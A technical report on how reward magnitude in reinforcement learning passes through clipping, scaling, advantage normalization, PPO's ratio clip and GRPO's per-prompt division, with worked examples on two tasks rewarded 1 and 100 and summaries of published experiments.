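# Reward size in reinforcement learning: whether larger payoffs mean stronger training, and whether a policy can learn to care about them

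## What a reward number does during training, and what there is to check

Reinforcement learning methods train a system by letting it act, scoring what it did and adjusting it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats reinforcement learning as a framework for making sequential decisions under uncertainty, with consequences that may come late. Researchers have long used it for games and for control problems such as steering robots. Companies now also use it to train language models, which write an answer to a prompt and receive a numerical score for it.

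The reward is a number that may come from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, or from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Someone chooses its size, so a correct answer can earn 1, 10 or 100. A reward of 100 may train the model more strongly than a reward of 1, and the model may also learn to treat the 100-point task as more important. Whether either happens depends on the code that turns rewards into changes to the model's weights, and engineers wrote much of that code to remove the effect of reward size.

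### From a reward to a change in the weights

A policy is the trained model, viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. For a language model, s can be the text so far and a the next token (a word or a piece of one). When only complete answers get a score, it is often simpler to let s be the prompt and a the whole answer. The model's weights, θ, determine these probabilities, and training changes them by changing θ.

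The return is the total reward of one attempt, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

In a one-step task, with one prompt, one answer and one score, the return is the reward. A policy's value, J(π), is the average return it would get over very many attempts. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Policy-gradient methods change θ in the direction in which J rises fastest. Nobody can compute that direction exactly for a large model, since it would take every possible answer, so the methods estimate it from a sample. The basic version is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. For each sampled action it changes the weights by

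Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The first factor, α, is the step size. The last, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled action more probable. Reward enters only through the middle factor, G − b, which multiplies a direction computed from the model. The intuition that bigger rewards mean stronger training is correct for this update, since doubling G − b moves the weights twice as far.

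The b in the formula is a baseline, a number that may depend on the situation but not on the action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average update. The average doesn't change because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one, so an equal push on every action cancels out. If every answer to some prompt scores either 100 or 101, REINFORCE with b = 0 pushes up the probability of each sampled answer with a weight of about 100, and the noise hides the useful difference of 1. With b near 100.5, it makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The difference G − b sets the direction and weight of the update. It estimates the advantage, which is how much better an action or answer did than the baseline.

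Two descendants of REINFORCE matter most for language models. PPO (proximal policy optimization) takes its baseline from an additional network that learns to predict the return. It also reuses each batch of attempts for several updates, commonly one to four, and therefore needs some limit on how far the policy drifts from the one that produced the batch. For this it computes the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of an action, and with A for the advantage it maximizes

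min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

An action with a positive advantage A has zero gradient once it becomes more than 1 + ε times as probable as before. An action with a negative advantage has zero gradient once it becomes less than 1 − ε times as probable as before. The clip applies to this probability ratio and does not limit the size of A.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the extra network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward, which serves as the baseline, from each answer's reward. Standard GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step this report calls per-prompt normalization. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses this definition. A variant called Dr. GRPO uses mean-centering only, meaning it subtracts the mean but does not divide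 by the standard deviation.

Many training runs add one or two terms that don't measure success at the task. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, with a weight called the temperature. A KL penalty discourages it from moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this phase of training, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. PPO implementations typically subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many training setups for reasoning models now omit the KL penalty.

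### What rescaling leaves alone

Suppose an engineer multiplies every reward in a run by the same positive constant c, called the reward scale. Every return is multiplied by c, so every policy's value goes from J(π) to c · J(π). If c is 100, policies that were worth 3 and 2 are now worth 300 and 200. The policies keep the same order, so the optimal policy doesn't change. In *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, Humphrys compares this to changing the unit of measurement and adds that c must be above zero. A negative constant would reverse the order.

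In a one-step task, adding a constant k to every reward also preserves the order of the policies, since each policy's value becomes J(π) + k. When the baseline is the mean of the rewards, it rises by k too, so the constant cancels out of the update.

This result concerns which policy is best, not how fast training reaches it or whether training reaches it at all. It also assumes that the objective contains only reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) states the invariance for ordinary control problems, in which no entropy bonus competes with the reward. For policies that maximize reward plus such a bonus, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that positive scaling does not, in general, leave the policy unchanged.

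Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best when attempts differ in length. For example, one policy might finish a maze in 2 steps with a total reward of 1, while another wanders for 10 steps and earns nothing. If the reward for every step rises by 1, with no discounting, the totals become 3 and 10, so the wandering policy scores higher. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) describes how subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it optimal to end the episode as fast as possible, and how adding a large enough constant makes it optimal to prolong the episode.

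They also give a correction for discounted tasks, which subtracts b from the reward of each ordinary step and b/(1 − γ) from the reward of the last one. With γ = 0.9 and b = 1, an ordinary step loses 1 and the final step loses 10. A one-step episode then loses 10, and a two-step episode loses 1 + 0.9 × 10, which is also 10. Every policy therefore loses the same discounted total, however long its episodes are. This is a special case of potential-based shaping, a family of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. The correction to the last step corresponds to the boundary condition that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for episodic tasks.

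If a language model gets a single score for its finished answer, adding a constant to that score does not change which policy is best. Adding a positive constant to the reward for each token favors longer answers, because the constant is added more times.

### Three outcomes, and why ratios matter

If a task has only two outcomes, success and failure, the size of the reward difference between them doesn't affect which policy is best, as long as success has the higher reward. With three outcomes, changing the sizes of the rewards can change the best policy even if their order stays the same. Suppose a policy can choose between a safe answer that always gets a reward of 1 and a gamble that gets a larger reward half the time and 0 otherwise. If the larger reward is 1.5, the gamble averages 0.75 and the safe answer is better. If it is 3, the gamble averages 1.5 and is the better choice.

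In general, for a gamble that succeeds with probability p, the gamble is the better choice exactly when

(best − middle) / (middle − worst) > (1 − p) / p

The left side is a ratio of reward differences. It is 0.5 for a top prize of 1.5 and 2 for a top prize of 3, and the threshold at p = 0.5 is 1. Multiplying all three rewards by 100, or adding 7 to each, does not change the ratio. The ratio measures relative reward size, which carries information that the reward scale does not. The underlying result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, from rational choice theory, that preferences over gambles determine a utility function only up to a positive factor and an added constant. Skalse and colleagues apply it to the rewards of reinforcement learning.

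Changing the size of one reward can change which behaviour is best even when chance plays no part. Humphrys builds a case in which one action brings the middle reward for several steps and the other brings the top reward later on. Raising only the top reward far enough makes the second action better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot. Cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, so cleaning the attic and bedroom (2.5) is better than cleaning the kitchen alone. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better. A robot trained on a simplified reward of 1 per room will rate the attic and bedroom above the kitchen in both cases, but this is wrong when the kitchen is worth 3. Code that caps all rewards at 1 makes the same simplification, whether or not anyone intended it.

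### One factor of 100, and three questions about it

Suppose a training run has two tasks. Success gives a reward of 1 on task A and 100 on task B, and failure gives 0 on both. The model attempts each task four times and succeeds twice on each. The factor of 100 is a relative reward size across tasks. Multiplying all rewards in the run by 7 would change the rewards for success to 7 and 700, but their ratio would still be 100.

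To compute actual updates, we can give each task its own single weight h and set the probability of success to 1/(1 + e^(−h)). Training starts at h = 0, where that probability is one half, so ∇ log π is +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. REINFORCE with the mean reward as its baseline and a step size of 0.01 gives the following updates.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 0, 0 |
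| Baseline | 0.5 | 50 |
| Advantage of a success | +0.5 | +50 |
| Advantage of a failure | −0.5 | −50 |
| Average gradient | 0.25 | 25 |
| Change in h | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Probability of success afterwards | 0.501 | 0.562 |

The factor of 100 remains in every row down to the change in the weight. A baseline that averages only the other three attempts would give advantages of about 0.67 and 67, which also differ by a factor of 100. If both tasks acted on the same weights, task B would supply 99 percent of the combined change.

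Someone who asks whether a model has anything at stake in training may mean any of three things, and the example shows how they differ.

Does a larger reward make a larger update? In this bare setup it does, by the full factor.

Given unlimited training, the 100-fold difference in reward doesn't change the final policy unless the tasks conflict. Both success probabilities climb toward 1, because success is the best outcome in each task whatever the size of its reward, but task B gets there sooner. If every update follows the average gradient, B reaches a 99 percent success rate after roughly 110 updates and task A after roughly 11,000. Real runs have a limited budget, so the difference can still matter. After 200 updates, the policy would succeed more than 99 percent of the time at B and about 62 percent of the time at A. When the tasks conflict, the difference can change the final policy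 even with unlimited training. Suppose a habit such as answering briefly helps on B and hurts on A, and the model cannot tell the tasks apart well enough to have the habit only on B. The best policy then includes the habit, unless it loses over 100 times as many successes on A as it gains on B.

Does the finished policy respond to the size of a payoff? Take the policy that succeeds 99 percent of the time at both tasks and give it a prompt which mentions that this attempt is worth 100 points. The question is whether it now works harder, checks more carefully or takes fewer risks than it would for 1 point. Such a tendency is payoff sensitivity, and a payoff size that the policy can read in its input is a stated payoff. Nothing in the example would have taught the policy to respond to one. The number 100 was in the training code, where it multiplied an update, and the model never had it as input.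 (Whether training can make reward itself into something that a model pursues is a further matter, and a contested one.)

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. In the earlier gamble, if each prompt states the top prize and the code rescales every average update to the same length, larger prizes never make larger updates. But updates from prompts that state a prize of 3 still push the policy toward gambling, and updates from prompts that state 1.5 push it toward the safe answer, so the policy can learn to choose based on the stated prize.

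### Where the factor can get lost

Few real configurations are as bare as the one in the table. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, show why engineers interfere with reward size at all: on Atari video games, a standard test bed at the time, the size of the training loss could differ by ten orders of magnitude from one game to another. They also list the places where a scaling factor can go, among them the rewards, the prediction errors, the losses, the gradients and the parameter updates. In a simple agent many of these are equivalent. With clipping or an adaptive optimizer in the pipeline they stop being equivalent, and the order of operations starts to matter. For a configuration that trains on tasks A and B, the places to look are, in this order:

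1. **PPO's handling of rewards and advantages.** Code may cap rewards at 1, after which A and B pay the same. It may also divide rewards by a running estimate of their size, or apply batch-wide normalization, which divides all advantages by one standard deviation computed over many different tasks.
2. **The division inside GRPO.** Per-prompt normalization gives each prompt its own divisor, and that divisor is 100 times larger for B. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt.
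3. **The sum, if there are several rewards.** A coefficient that looks small in the configuration file need not stay small. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyzes groups in which every attempt at the task fails, and shows that normalization can cancel the coefficient of a minor bonus and stretch the bonus to full strength.
4. **The entropy bonus and the KL penalty.** Their coefficients are in the same currency as the reward, so here even the common reward scale can affect the policy that training ends at.
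5. **The optimizer.** Gradient clipping puts a ceiling on the length of an update, and adaptive optimizers such as Adam divide by the recent size of the gradients. A factor of 100 may reach the gradient intact and go no further.
6. **The policy's input.** If neither the prompt nor anything else the model can observe distinguishes a payoff of 100 from a payoff of 1, the policy has nothing to respond to, however much of the factor got through the first five stages.

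## Check how PPO clips, rescales and normalizes rewards

PPO code can change the size of the reward and then the size of the advantage, and its clip on the probability ratio can then cut an answer's gradient to zero. Reward size also affects how well PPO trains its critic, the network that supplies the baseline. Two PPO runs can therefore treat the 100-fold difference between tasks A and B in opposite ways.

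### Clipping the rewards

Reward clipping became common with DQN (deep Q-network), a system that learned to play many Atari games in 2015. Its designers wanted to use the same training parameters for every game, but scores differ widely between games, so they clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. After clipping, each is worth 1, so training favors collecting rewards often, whatever their size.

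In the running example, this clip reduces the reward for task B from 100 to 1. Both tasks then get advantages of ±0.5, and B needs about 11,000 updates to reach a 99 percent success rate instead of about 110. Clipping can also change which behavior is best. The gamble described earlier gives a reward of 3 or 0 with equal probability, so its average of 1.5 is better than a safe reward of 1. Capping rewards at 1 lowers that average to 0.5, which makes the safe answer better no matter how large the gamble's top reward was before the cap.

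PPO implementations usually clip rewards to a wider range. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine operations in a standard OpenAI implementation of PPO that the original PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. One divides the rewards by a running measure of their spread. Another clips them, usually to between −5 and 5 or −10 and 10.

The order of clipping and rescaling matters. The rewards for the eight attempts in the running example have a standard deviation of about 43. Dividing by it first turns rewards of 1 and 100 into 0.023 and 2.3, so a clip at 10 has no effect. Clipping first turns them into 1 and 10, which reduces the difference between them from 99 to 9 before the division.

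Even when the division comes first, the clip can reduce large rewards that are rare. Suppose the policy succeeds at B only once in 500 attempts and still succeeds at A half the time. The standard deviation over both tasks is then about 3.2, so division turns the reward for B into 31 and the reward for A into 0.31. The clip then reduces B's reward to 10, which lowers the ratio between the rewards from 100 to about 32. The ratio will return to 100 once the policy succeeds at B often enough to raise the standard deviation to 10.

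### Dividing by a constant or by a running spread

Dividing every reward by the same constant only changes the reward scale. PPO's usual scheme instead divides by an estimate that the code updates during training. The code keeps a running discounted sum of rewards, R ← γR + r, and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of R over the run so far. It does not subtract the mean, so a reward of 0 stays 0. For one-step tasks, if the sum restarts with each attempt, the divisor is the standard deviation of the rewards.

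Once the run has gathered enough data, the divisor hardly changes within a batch, and the 100-fold difference between A and B remains. The difference disappears if A and B are trained in separate runs. The standard deviation is 0.5 for A alone and 50 for B alone, so a success counts as 2 in either run. The same thing happens within a single run if the code keeps separate statistics for each task. It therefore helps to check in the configuration how many tasks share one divisor.

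The divisor can also change during a run. While the policy fails every attempt at B, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.43 and a success at A counts as 2.3. As successes at B become common, the standard deviation rises toward 43 and the same success at A shrinks toward 0.023, so training on A becomes a hundred times weaker even though A hasn't changed.

Schaul and colleagues work out a more careful divisor for methods that learn by temporal-difference errors. Such an error is the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, minus the prediction for the current state. They divide each error by σ, where

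σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) · E(G²)

Here R is the reward of a step and G is the return from that step onward. The discount γ has a variance because it is set to zero on the last step of an episode. In a one-step task every step is the last, so γ is always zero, the second term vanishes, and σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards.

The second term handles long episodes. If every step gives a reward of 10 or 11, the rewards barely vary, but the returns can reach the hundreds, and dividing by the spread of the rewards alone would leave very large errors. They also warn that the first large reward of a run has to enter the statistics before the code uses it for an update, or the update may be enormous.

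### Why the critic needs rewards of a suitable size

Skipping the division can make early updates noisy, even though scaling every reward by a common factor preserves the order of the policies. The critic has to learn the size of the returns from scratch, and a new network typically outputs small numbers. If the rewards are far smaller than these outputs, the early advantages consist mostly of the critic's random errors. If the rewards are far larger, the critic's predictions are too small to serve as a baseline, and the updates stay noisy until those predictions grow.

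The size of the target also affects the critic's training. With plain gradient descent on a squared error, the update to the last layer grows in proportion to the error. For the layers below, backpropagation multiplies the error by the last layer's weights, which also have to grow with the targets. van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that each doubling of the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers. By that rule, making the returns 100 times larger makes those updates 10,000 times larger. If the policy and critic share layers, updates that large can also disturb the policy.

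PPO's critic also depends on reward scale through value clipping, one of the operations that Engstrom and colleagues list. The standard code clips the critic's predictions around their previous values, using the same ε as for the probability ratio. Once a prediction has moved ε toward its target, the loss stops moving it further on that batch. With ε = 0.2, a prediction that starts at 0 needs about 3 batches to reach the correct value of 0.5 for task A, and about 250 to reach 50 for task B. If the code first divides all rewards by 43, the correct value for B is about 1.2, which takes 6 batches to reach.

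PopArt, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues propose, normalizes the critic's targets and leaves the rewards as they are. It tracks a mean μ and a standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network to predict (target − μ)/σ. When μ and σ change, every prediction in original units would jump, so the method adjusts the last layer to cancel the change:

W_new = (σ/σ_new) · W and b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

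For example, suppose μ goes from 0 to 50 and σ from 1 to 50. A normalized output of 0.5, which represented a return of 0.5, becomes −0.99, which still represents 0.5 because −0.99 × 50 + 50 = 0.5. The statistics update before the network does, so the first huge target cannot cause a huge step. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running statistics, every normalized target stays within ±100.

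They tested PopArt on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, a refinement of DQN. Without reward clipping, the typical size of the gradient varied by more than six orders of magnitude across games. Clipping reduced that range to almost four orders of magnitude, and PopArt without clipping reduced it to less than two. Scores with PopArt were at least as good as with clipping on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4 percent.

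The learned behavior changed more than the median score. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent hunted ghosts, while the agent trained on clipped rewards pursued them no more than pellets. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to go straight for the mothership, which brings many points and opens the next level. The agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored higher. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to rewards within a dozen or so seconds. The two games are good evidence that relative reward size affects the policy when the code preserves it, and that this need not raise the score.

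*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) later used PopArt to balance many tasks in one network, with separate statistics for each game. The learned mean passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never went above 15 in Bowling. Without reward clipping, the comparison agents learned nothing on at least half of the games. Separate statistics would mean dividing by 0.5 for task A and by 50 for task B. If the code also computes the policy's advantages in these units, both tasks get advantages of ±1 and the factor of 100 is gone. The method is meant to do this when the tasks' point systems are arbitrary, but it also removes the extra weight an engineer intended by setting the reward for B at 100.

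For unclipped rewards in Atari, a different method overtook PopArt. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents such as Agent57 passed the value targets through a function that compresses large numbers. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses a critic for language models that can only output numbers between the lowest and highest possible reward. In a task with rewards of 0 or 1, an ordinary critic predicted values outside that range and made training unstable. The bound works well when all tasks share a range, but a common range of 0 to 100 would do little to restrain predictions for task A.

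### What experiments on reward scaling found

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran early experiments on simulated robots. They multiplied the rewards by a range of constants while training with DDPG, another method that combines a policy with a critic. On the running task HalfCheetah, learning failed with constants below 0.01. The effects were large but inconsistent across tasks and constants, and they changed when the networks normalized their internal activations. These results do not carry over directly to PPO, because DDPG doesn't normalize advantages and trains its policy to maximize the value the critic predicts.

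Engstrom and colleagues tested PPO by switching four of the nine operations on and off in all 16 combinations. They trained five agents per combination on two walking tasks. The highest scores required three of these operations, including reward scaling. Because they picked the best learning rate for each combination separately, a badly chosen policy step size cannot easily explain this result. They also compared standard PPO with a version that had none of the nine operations.

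| Task | Standard PPO | PPO without the nine operations |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 |

Standard PPO scored 17 to 20 percent higher, though this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rewards.

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) replaced the running estimate with a constant and got the same performance on tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. On Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, scaling the rewards more than doubled the average score. They suspect the constant matters because it brings the rewards to the size of the untrained critic's outputs, but say this needs further work.

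Their gain is far larger than the 17 to 20 percent that all nine operations brought in the earlier study. The critic's learning rate is a likely reason. Hsu and colleagues fixed it at 0.00002, while Engstrom and colleagues tuned it and chose 0.0002 to 0.0004 for the stripped-down version. A critic that learns ten times more slowly benefits more from small targets. Neither study tested this directly, but the explanation fits the suspicion about the critic.

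In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with PPO on scores from a model of human preferences. Reward scaling had almost no effect on the pattern of training. Two features of their setup may explain why scaling mattered so little. First, the reward model learned from pairs of answers, with a loss that flattens out once the better answer leads by a few points, so its scores were probably of moderate size already. Second, the critic started as a copy of the reward model, which would give its outputs roughly the right size. The second explanation is weaker, because other starting points for the critic changed only the early phase of training and led to similar final results.

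Zheng and colleagues steadied training for a while with a harsher treatment. They subtracted the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation and clipped the result, in one setting at ±0.3. If rewards follow a bell curve, about three quarters of them lie outside those limits. Most answers would then receive either 0.3 or −0.3, and a brilliant answer would get the same reward as one slightly above average. Looser limits led to higher rewards later in training, but in their experiments higher rewards did not reliably mean that people preferred the answers.

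### Normalizing advantages across the batch

Batch-wide normalization replaces each advantage A with

Ã = (A − m)/s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all advantages in the batch. In the running example, assume that the critic is exact, so that it predicts 0.5 for A and 50 for B. The batch then holds two advantages each of +0.5, −0.5, +50 and −50. Their mean is 0, and their standard deviation is

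s = √((4 × 0.5² + 4 × 50²)/8) ≈ 35.4

The advantages become about ±0.014 for A and ±1.41 for B. B's are still 100 times larger than A's, because the code divided all of them by the same number. If the batch had held only task A, its advantages would have been ±1, so including B made them about 70 times smaller. With the step size of 0.01, the weight for A now moves by 0.00007 per update and the weight for B by 0.007.

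The following table compares this with the operations on rewards. Each row applies one operation by itself.

| Operation | Advantage of a success at A | Advantage of a success at B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Clip rewards to ±1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Divide rewards by one shared spread | 0.012 | 1.16 | 100 |
| Divide rewards by each task's own spread | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Batch-wide advantage normalization | 0.014 | 1.41 | 100 |

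Multiplying every reward in the run by 7 would not change the last row, because batch-wide normalization removes the overall reward scale. Raising only the reward for B from 100 to 1,000 leaves B at ±1.41 and reduces A to ±0.0014, so the larger reward weakens the training on A without strengthening the training on B.

A few large advantages are enough to shrink the others when a batch is normalized. If B makes up a fraction f of the batch and has far larger advantages than the rest, its normalized advantages are about ±1/√f. With one attempt in a hundred on B, they are about ±10 and those for A are about ±0.1, so the other 99 attempts get a tenth of the weight they would have had without B.

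Many implementations compute m and s over each minibatch, the part of the batch used for a single update, so the result depends on how the code mixes the tasks. A minibatch that contains only A or only B gets advantages of ±1. If the data loader groups prompts by task, the factor of 100 disappears, even though the normalization step looks the same in the configuration file.

Subtracting the mean can also distort the update. Suppose the policy happens to succeed at B three times out of four. The mean advantage over the eight attempts is now 12.5, so a success at A has an advantage of 0.5 − 12.5 = −12 before the division. The update pushes successes at A down because the policy was lucky at B. It pushes failures at A down by about as much, so the two effects nearly cancel when A has equal numbers of both. If A also has three successes and one failure, they don't cancel, and the update makes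 success at A less likely. This is less of a problem in large batches, where the mean is close to zero.

### Normalization close to the best policy

As a policy improves, its advantages and updates should shrink, because little remains to learn once nearly every answer is correct and the critic predicts this. Qi and colleagues object to batch-wide normalization because it prevents this shrinking. Suppose four correct answers each earn a reward of 1 and the critic predicts 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. The advantages are 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and they differ only because of the critic's errors. Normalization turns them into +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training pushes down the probability of two correct answers as strongly as in an ordinary update.

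They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve some of the time. A sound method should reach a reward of nearly 1 on such a small set. With normalization, the advantages kept growing as the reward approached that level. Without it, they stayed small. The training reward was about the same either way, but the model trained without normalization scored higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest outside the training set.

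On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, removing the normalization helped only modestly. Qi and colleagues suggest that training was too short for the problem to show, and they still recommend leaving normalization off by default. Their full method, Best Practice Critic Optimization, combines raw advantages with the bounded critic and several other changes. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with it kept improving, while one trained with a conventional critic-based method stalled after about 100 steps. The two methods differed in both the critic's bound and the normalization, so the result can't be attributed to raw advantages alone.

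A side effect of this recommendation is that, without normalization, the advantages again depend on the reward scale. Doubling every reward doubles the advantages, but whether the weights also move twice as far depends on the optimizer.

Normalization did better in robot simulations. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO more than 4.3 million times on five simulated robots. They tried 625 combinations of settings for four parameters, including the step sizes of the policy and critic, and turned off reward clipping and reward scaling to keep them from affecting the comparison. For each variant of PPO, they measured the score with the best settings for each robot and the sensitivity, which is how much of that score is lost when all five robots share the same settings.

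Every form of advantage normalization raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity to hyperparameters. Normalizing each minibatch gave the best trade-off, raising the score more than the sensitivity. This contradicts a common reason for normalizing, that it makes a method easier to tune. Hsu and colleagues had found that normalization helped on some individual tasks and hurt on others. They noted that the spread of the raw advantages falls quickly on some tasks and slowly rises on others, so dividing by it effectively makes unplanned changes to the step size during training.

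Two of the variants Adkins and colleagues tested divide advantages by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. In the running example that gap is roughly 100, so the advantages become ±0.005 for A and ±0.5 for B, which keeps the ratio between them. One of the two variants also sets a minimum for the divisor. This prevents tiny advantages from becoming very large when all returns are alike, the situation that worries Qi and colleagues. But the reward scale then matters again for any run where the gap is below the minimum.

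### Where the ratio clip stops a large advantage

PPO's last operation is to clip the probability ratio ρ. In the first update on a batch, the policy has not changed yet, so ρ is 1, the clip has no effect, and the advantage enters the gradient at full size.

In this example, task B has raw advantages of ±50, a step size of 0.01 and ε = 0.2, and the code uses the same batch for four updates. The limit for a success is a probability of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

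1. The first update moves the weight by 0.25 and raises the probability of success to 0.562. The ratio is 1.12, which is inside the limit.
2. The second update moves the weight by nearly as much again, and the probability reaches 0.622. The ratio is now 1.24. The failures have dropped from 0.5 to 0.378, a ratio of 0.76, which is below their limit of 0.8.
3. The third and fourth updates get no gradient from any attempt at B.

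The weight for task A moves by 0.0025 per update, and the probability for A ends the batch at 0.5025, far below its limit. After four updates, the weight for B has moved about 50 times as far as the weight for A, compared with 95 times without the clip.

A larger reward can still matter in the first update, before the clip takes effect. If the reward for success at B were 1,000, that update alone would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.92, far past the limit. With much smaller steps and many more updates per batch, rewards of 100 and 1,000 would both raise the probability to just over 0.6 and no further. The larger reward would take a tenth as many updates to get there.

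The clip is only a soft limit on the ratio. Engstrom and colleagues tracked the largest ratio while training on Humanoid and found it above 1 + ε throughout. They also trained PPO with the ratio clip switched off and the other operations tuned. This version scored 831 on Humanoid, compared with 806 for standard PPO, but did somewhat worse than standard PPO on the other two tasks. Hsu and colleagues add that the clip only removes the gradient, so it does not pull a policy back once it has overshot. If an update has moved an answer's probability the wrong way, for instance by making a success less likely, the gradient remains and can correct the mistake.

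They also show that the limit can keep PPO from learning the best action. In their test, half of 100 actions gave no reward, nearly all the rest gave about 0.5, and one gave 1. PPO settled on actions worth 0.5 in about half of the runs. When a batch missed the best action, the updates raised the probability of the mediocre ones by as much as the clip allowed, and the best action became rarer in the next batch. Versions of PPO with a KL penalty in place of the clip found the best action reliably. PPO failed mainly because the policy seldom tried the best action, so a larger reward for that action would not have helped in the runs that never sampled it.

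For language models, a limit on the probability ratio allows rare tokens a smaller absolute change than common ones. With ε = 0.2, the upper limit is 0.012 for a token that starts at a probability of 0.01, and 0.6 for one that starts at 0.5. Qi and colleagues use a variant, DPPO, that allows every token the same absolute change. In their small test, training with the ordinary clip collapsed after an early rise, while training with DPPO stayed stable.

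How often PPO clips depends on how many updates it makes from each batch. Qi and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 answers into four minibatches and used every answer once. The first minibatch always starts at a ratio of 1, and later ones can reach the clip limit only because earlier updates changed the policy. If a run makes a single update per batch, clipping never occurs, and the advantages enter the gradient in the proportions set by earlier operations. In runs with more updates per batch, logging the share of clipped tokens for each task shows whether a highly rewarded task has reached the limit while the policy is still changing on the others.

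## Check whether GRPO divides by the spread within each prompt

GRPO keeps PPO's clip on the probability ratio but has no critic for the reward size to affect. Before the clip, the standard version divides rewards by their spread within each prompt, which removes the 100-fold difference between tasks A and B.

### How a factor on one prompt's rewards cancels

For a group of G answers to one prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the standard advantage of answer i is

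Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If all the rewards in a group are equal, dividing by the standard deviation gives 0/0, which *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) defines as 0. Multiplying every reward in the group by a positive factor c multiplies both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation by c, so c cancels. Code usually adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only when the rewards differ by similarly tiny amounts.

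Each prompt has its own divisor, 0.5 for task A and 50 for task B, so successes get an advantage of +1 and failures get −1 on both tasks. The table below compares this with the alternatives, using a step size of 0.01 as before.

| Divisor, after subtracting the group mean | Advantage of a success at A | Advantage of a success at B | Change in h for A | Change in h for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean-centering only) | 0.5 | 50 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
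| Standard deviation of the prompt's own rewards | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation of all rewards in the batch | 0.012 | 1.16 | 0.00006 | 0.0058 |
| Standard deviation of all centered rewards in the batch | 0.014 | 1.41 | 0.00007 | 0.0071 |

With per-prompt normalization, the two tasks also improve at the same speed. If groups are large and every update follows the average gradient, both success rates reach 72 percent after 200 updates and 99 percent after about 2,000. Without the division by the spread, reaching 99 percent takes about 110 updates for B and 11,000 for A.

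ModelScope's *REINFORCE++*, a documentation page for the training library ms-swift, describes the schemes in the last two rows. Both restore the ratio of 100, but their results differ once the policy has mastered B and every answer there earns 100. B then produces no update under either scheme. One scheme divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards in the batch. These still range from 0 to 100, so the standard deviation is about 50 and a success at A gets an advantage of only 0.01. The other scheme divides by the standard deviation after centering. B's centered rewards are all 0, so the standard deviation over the batch is 0.35 and a success at A gets 1.41. Dividing by the spread of the raw rewards therefore makes training on A 140 times weaker.

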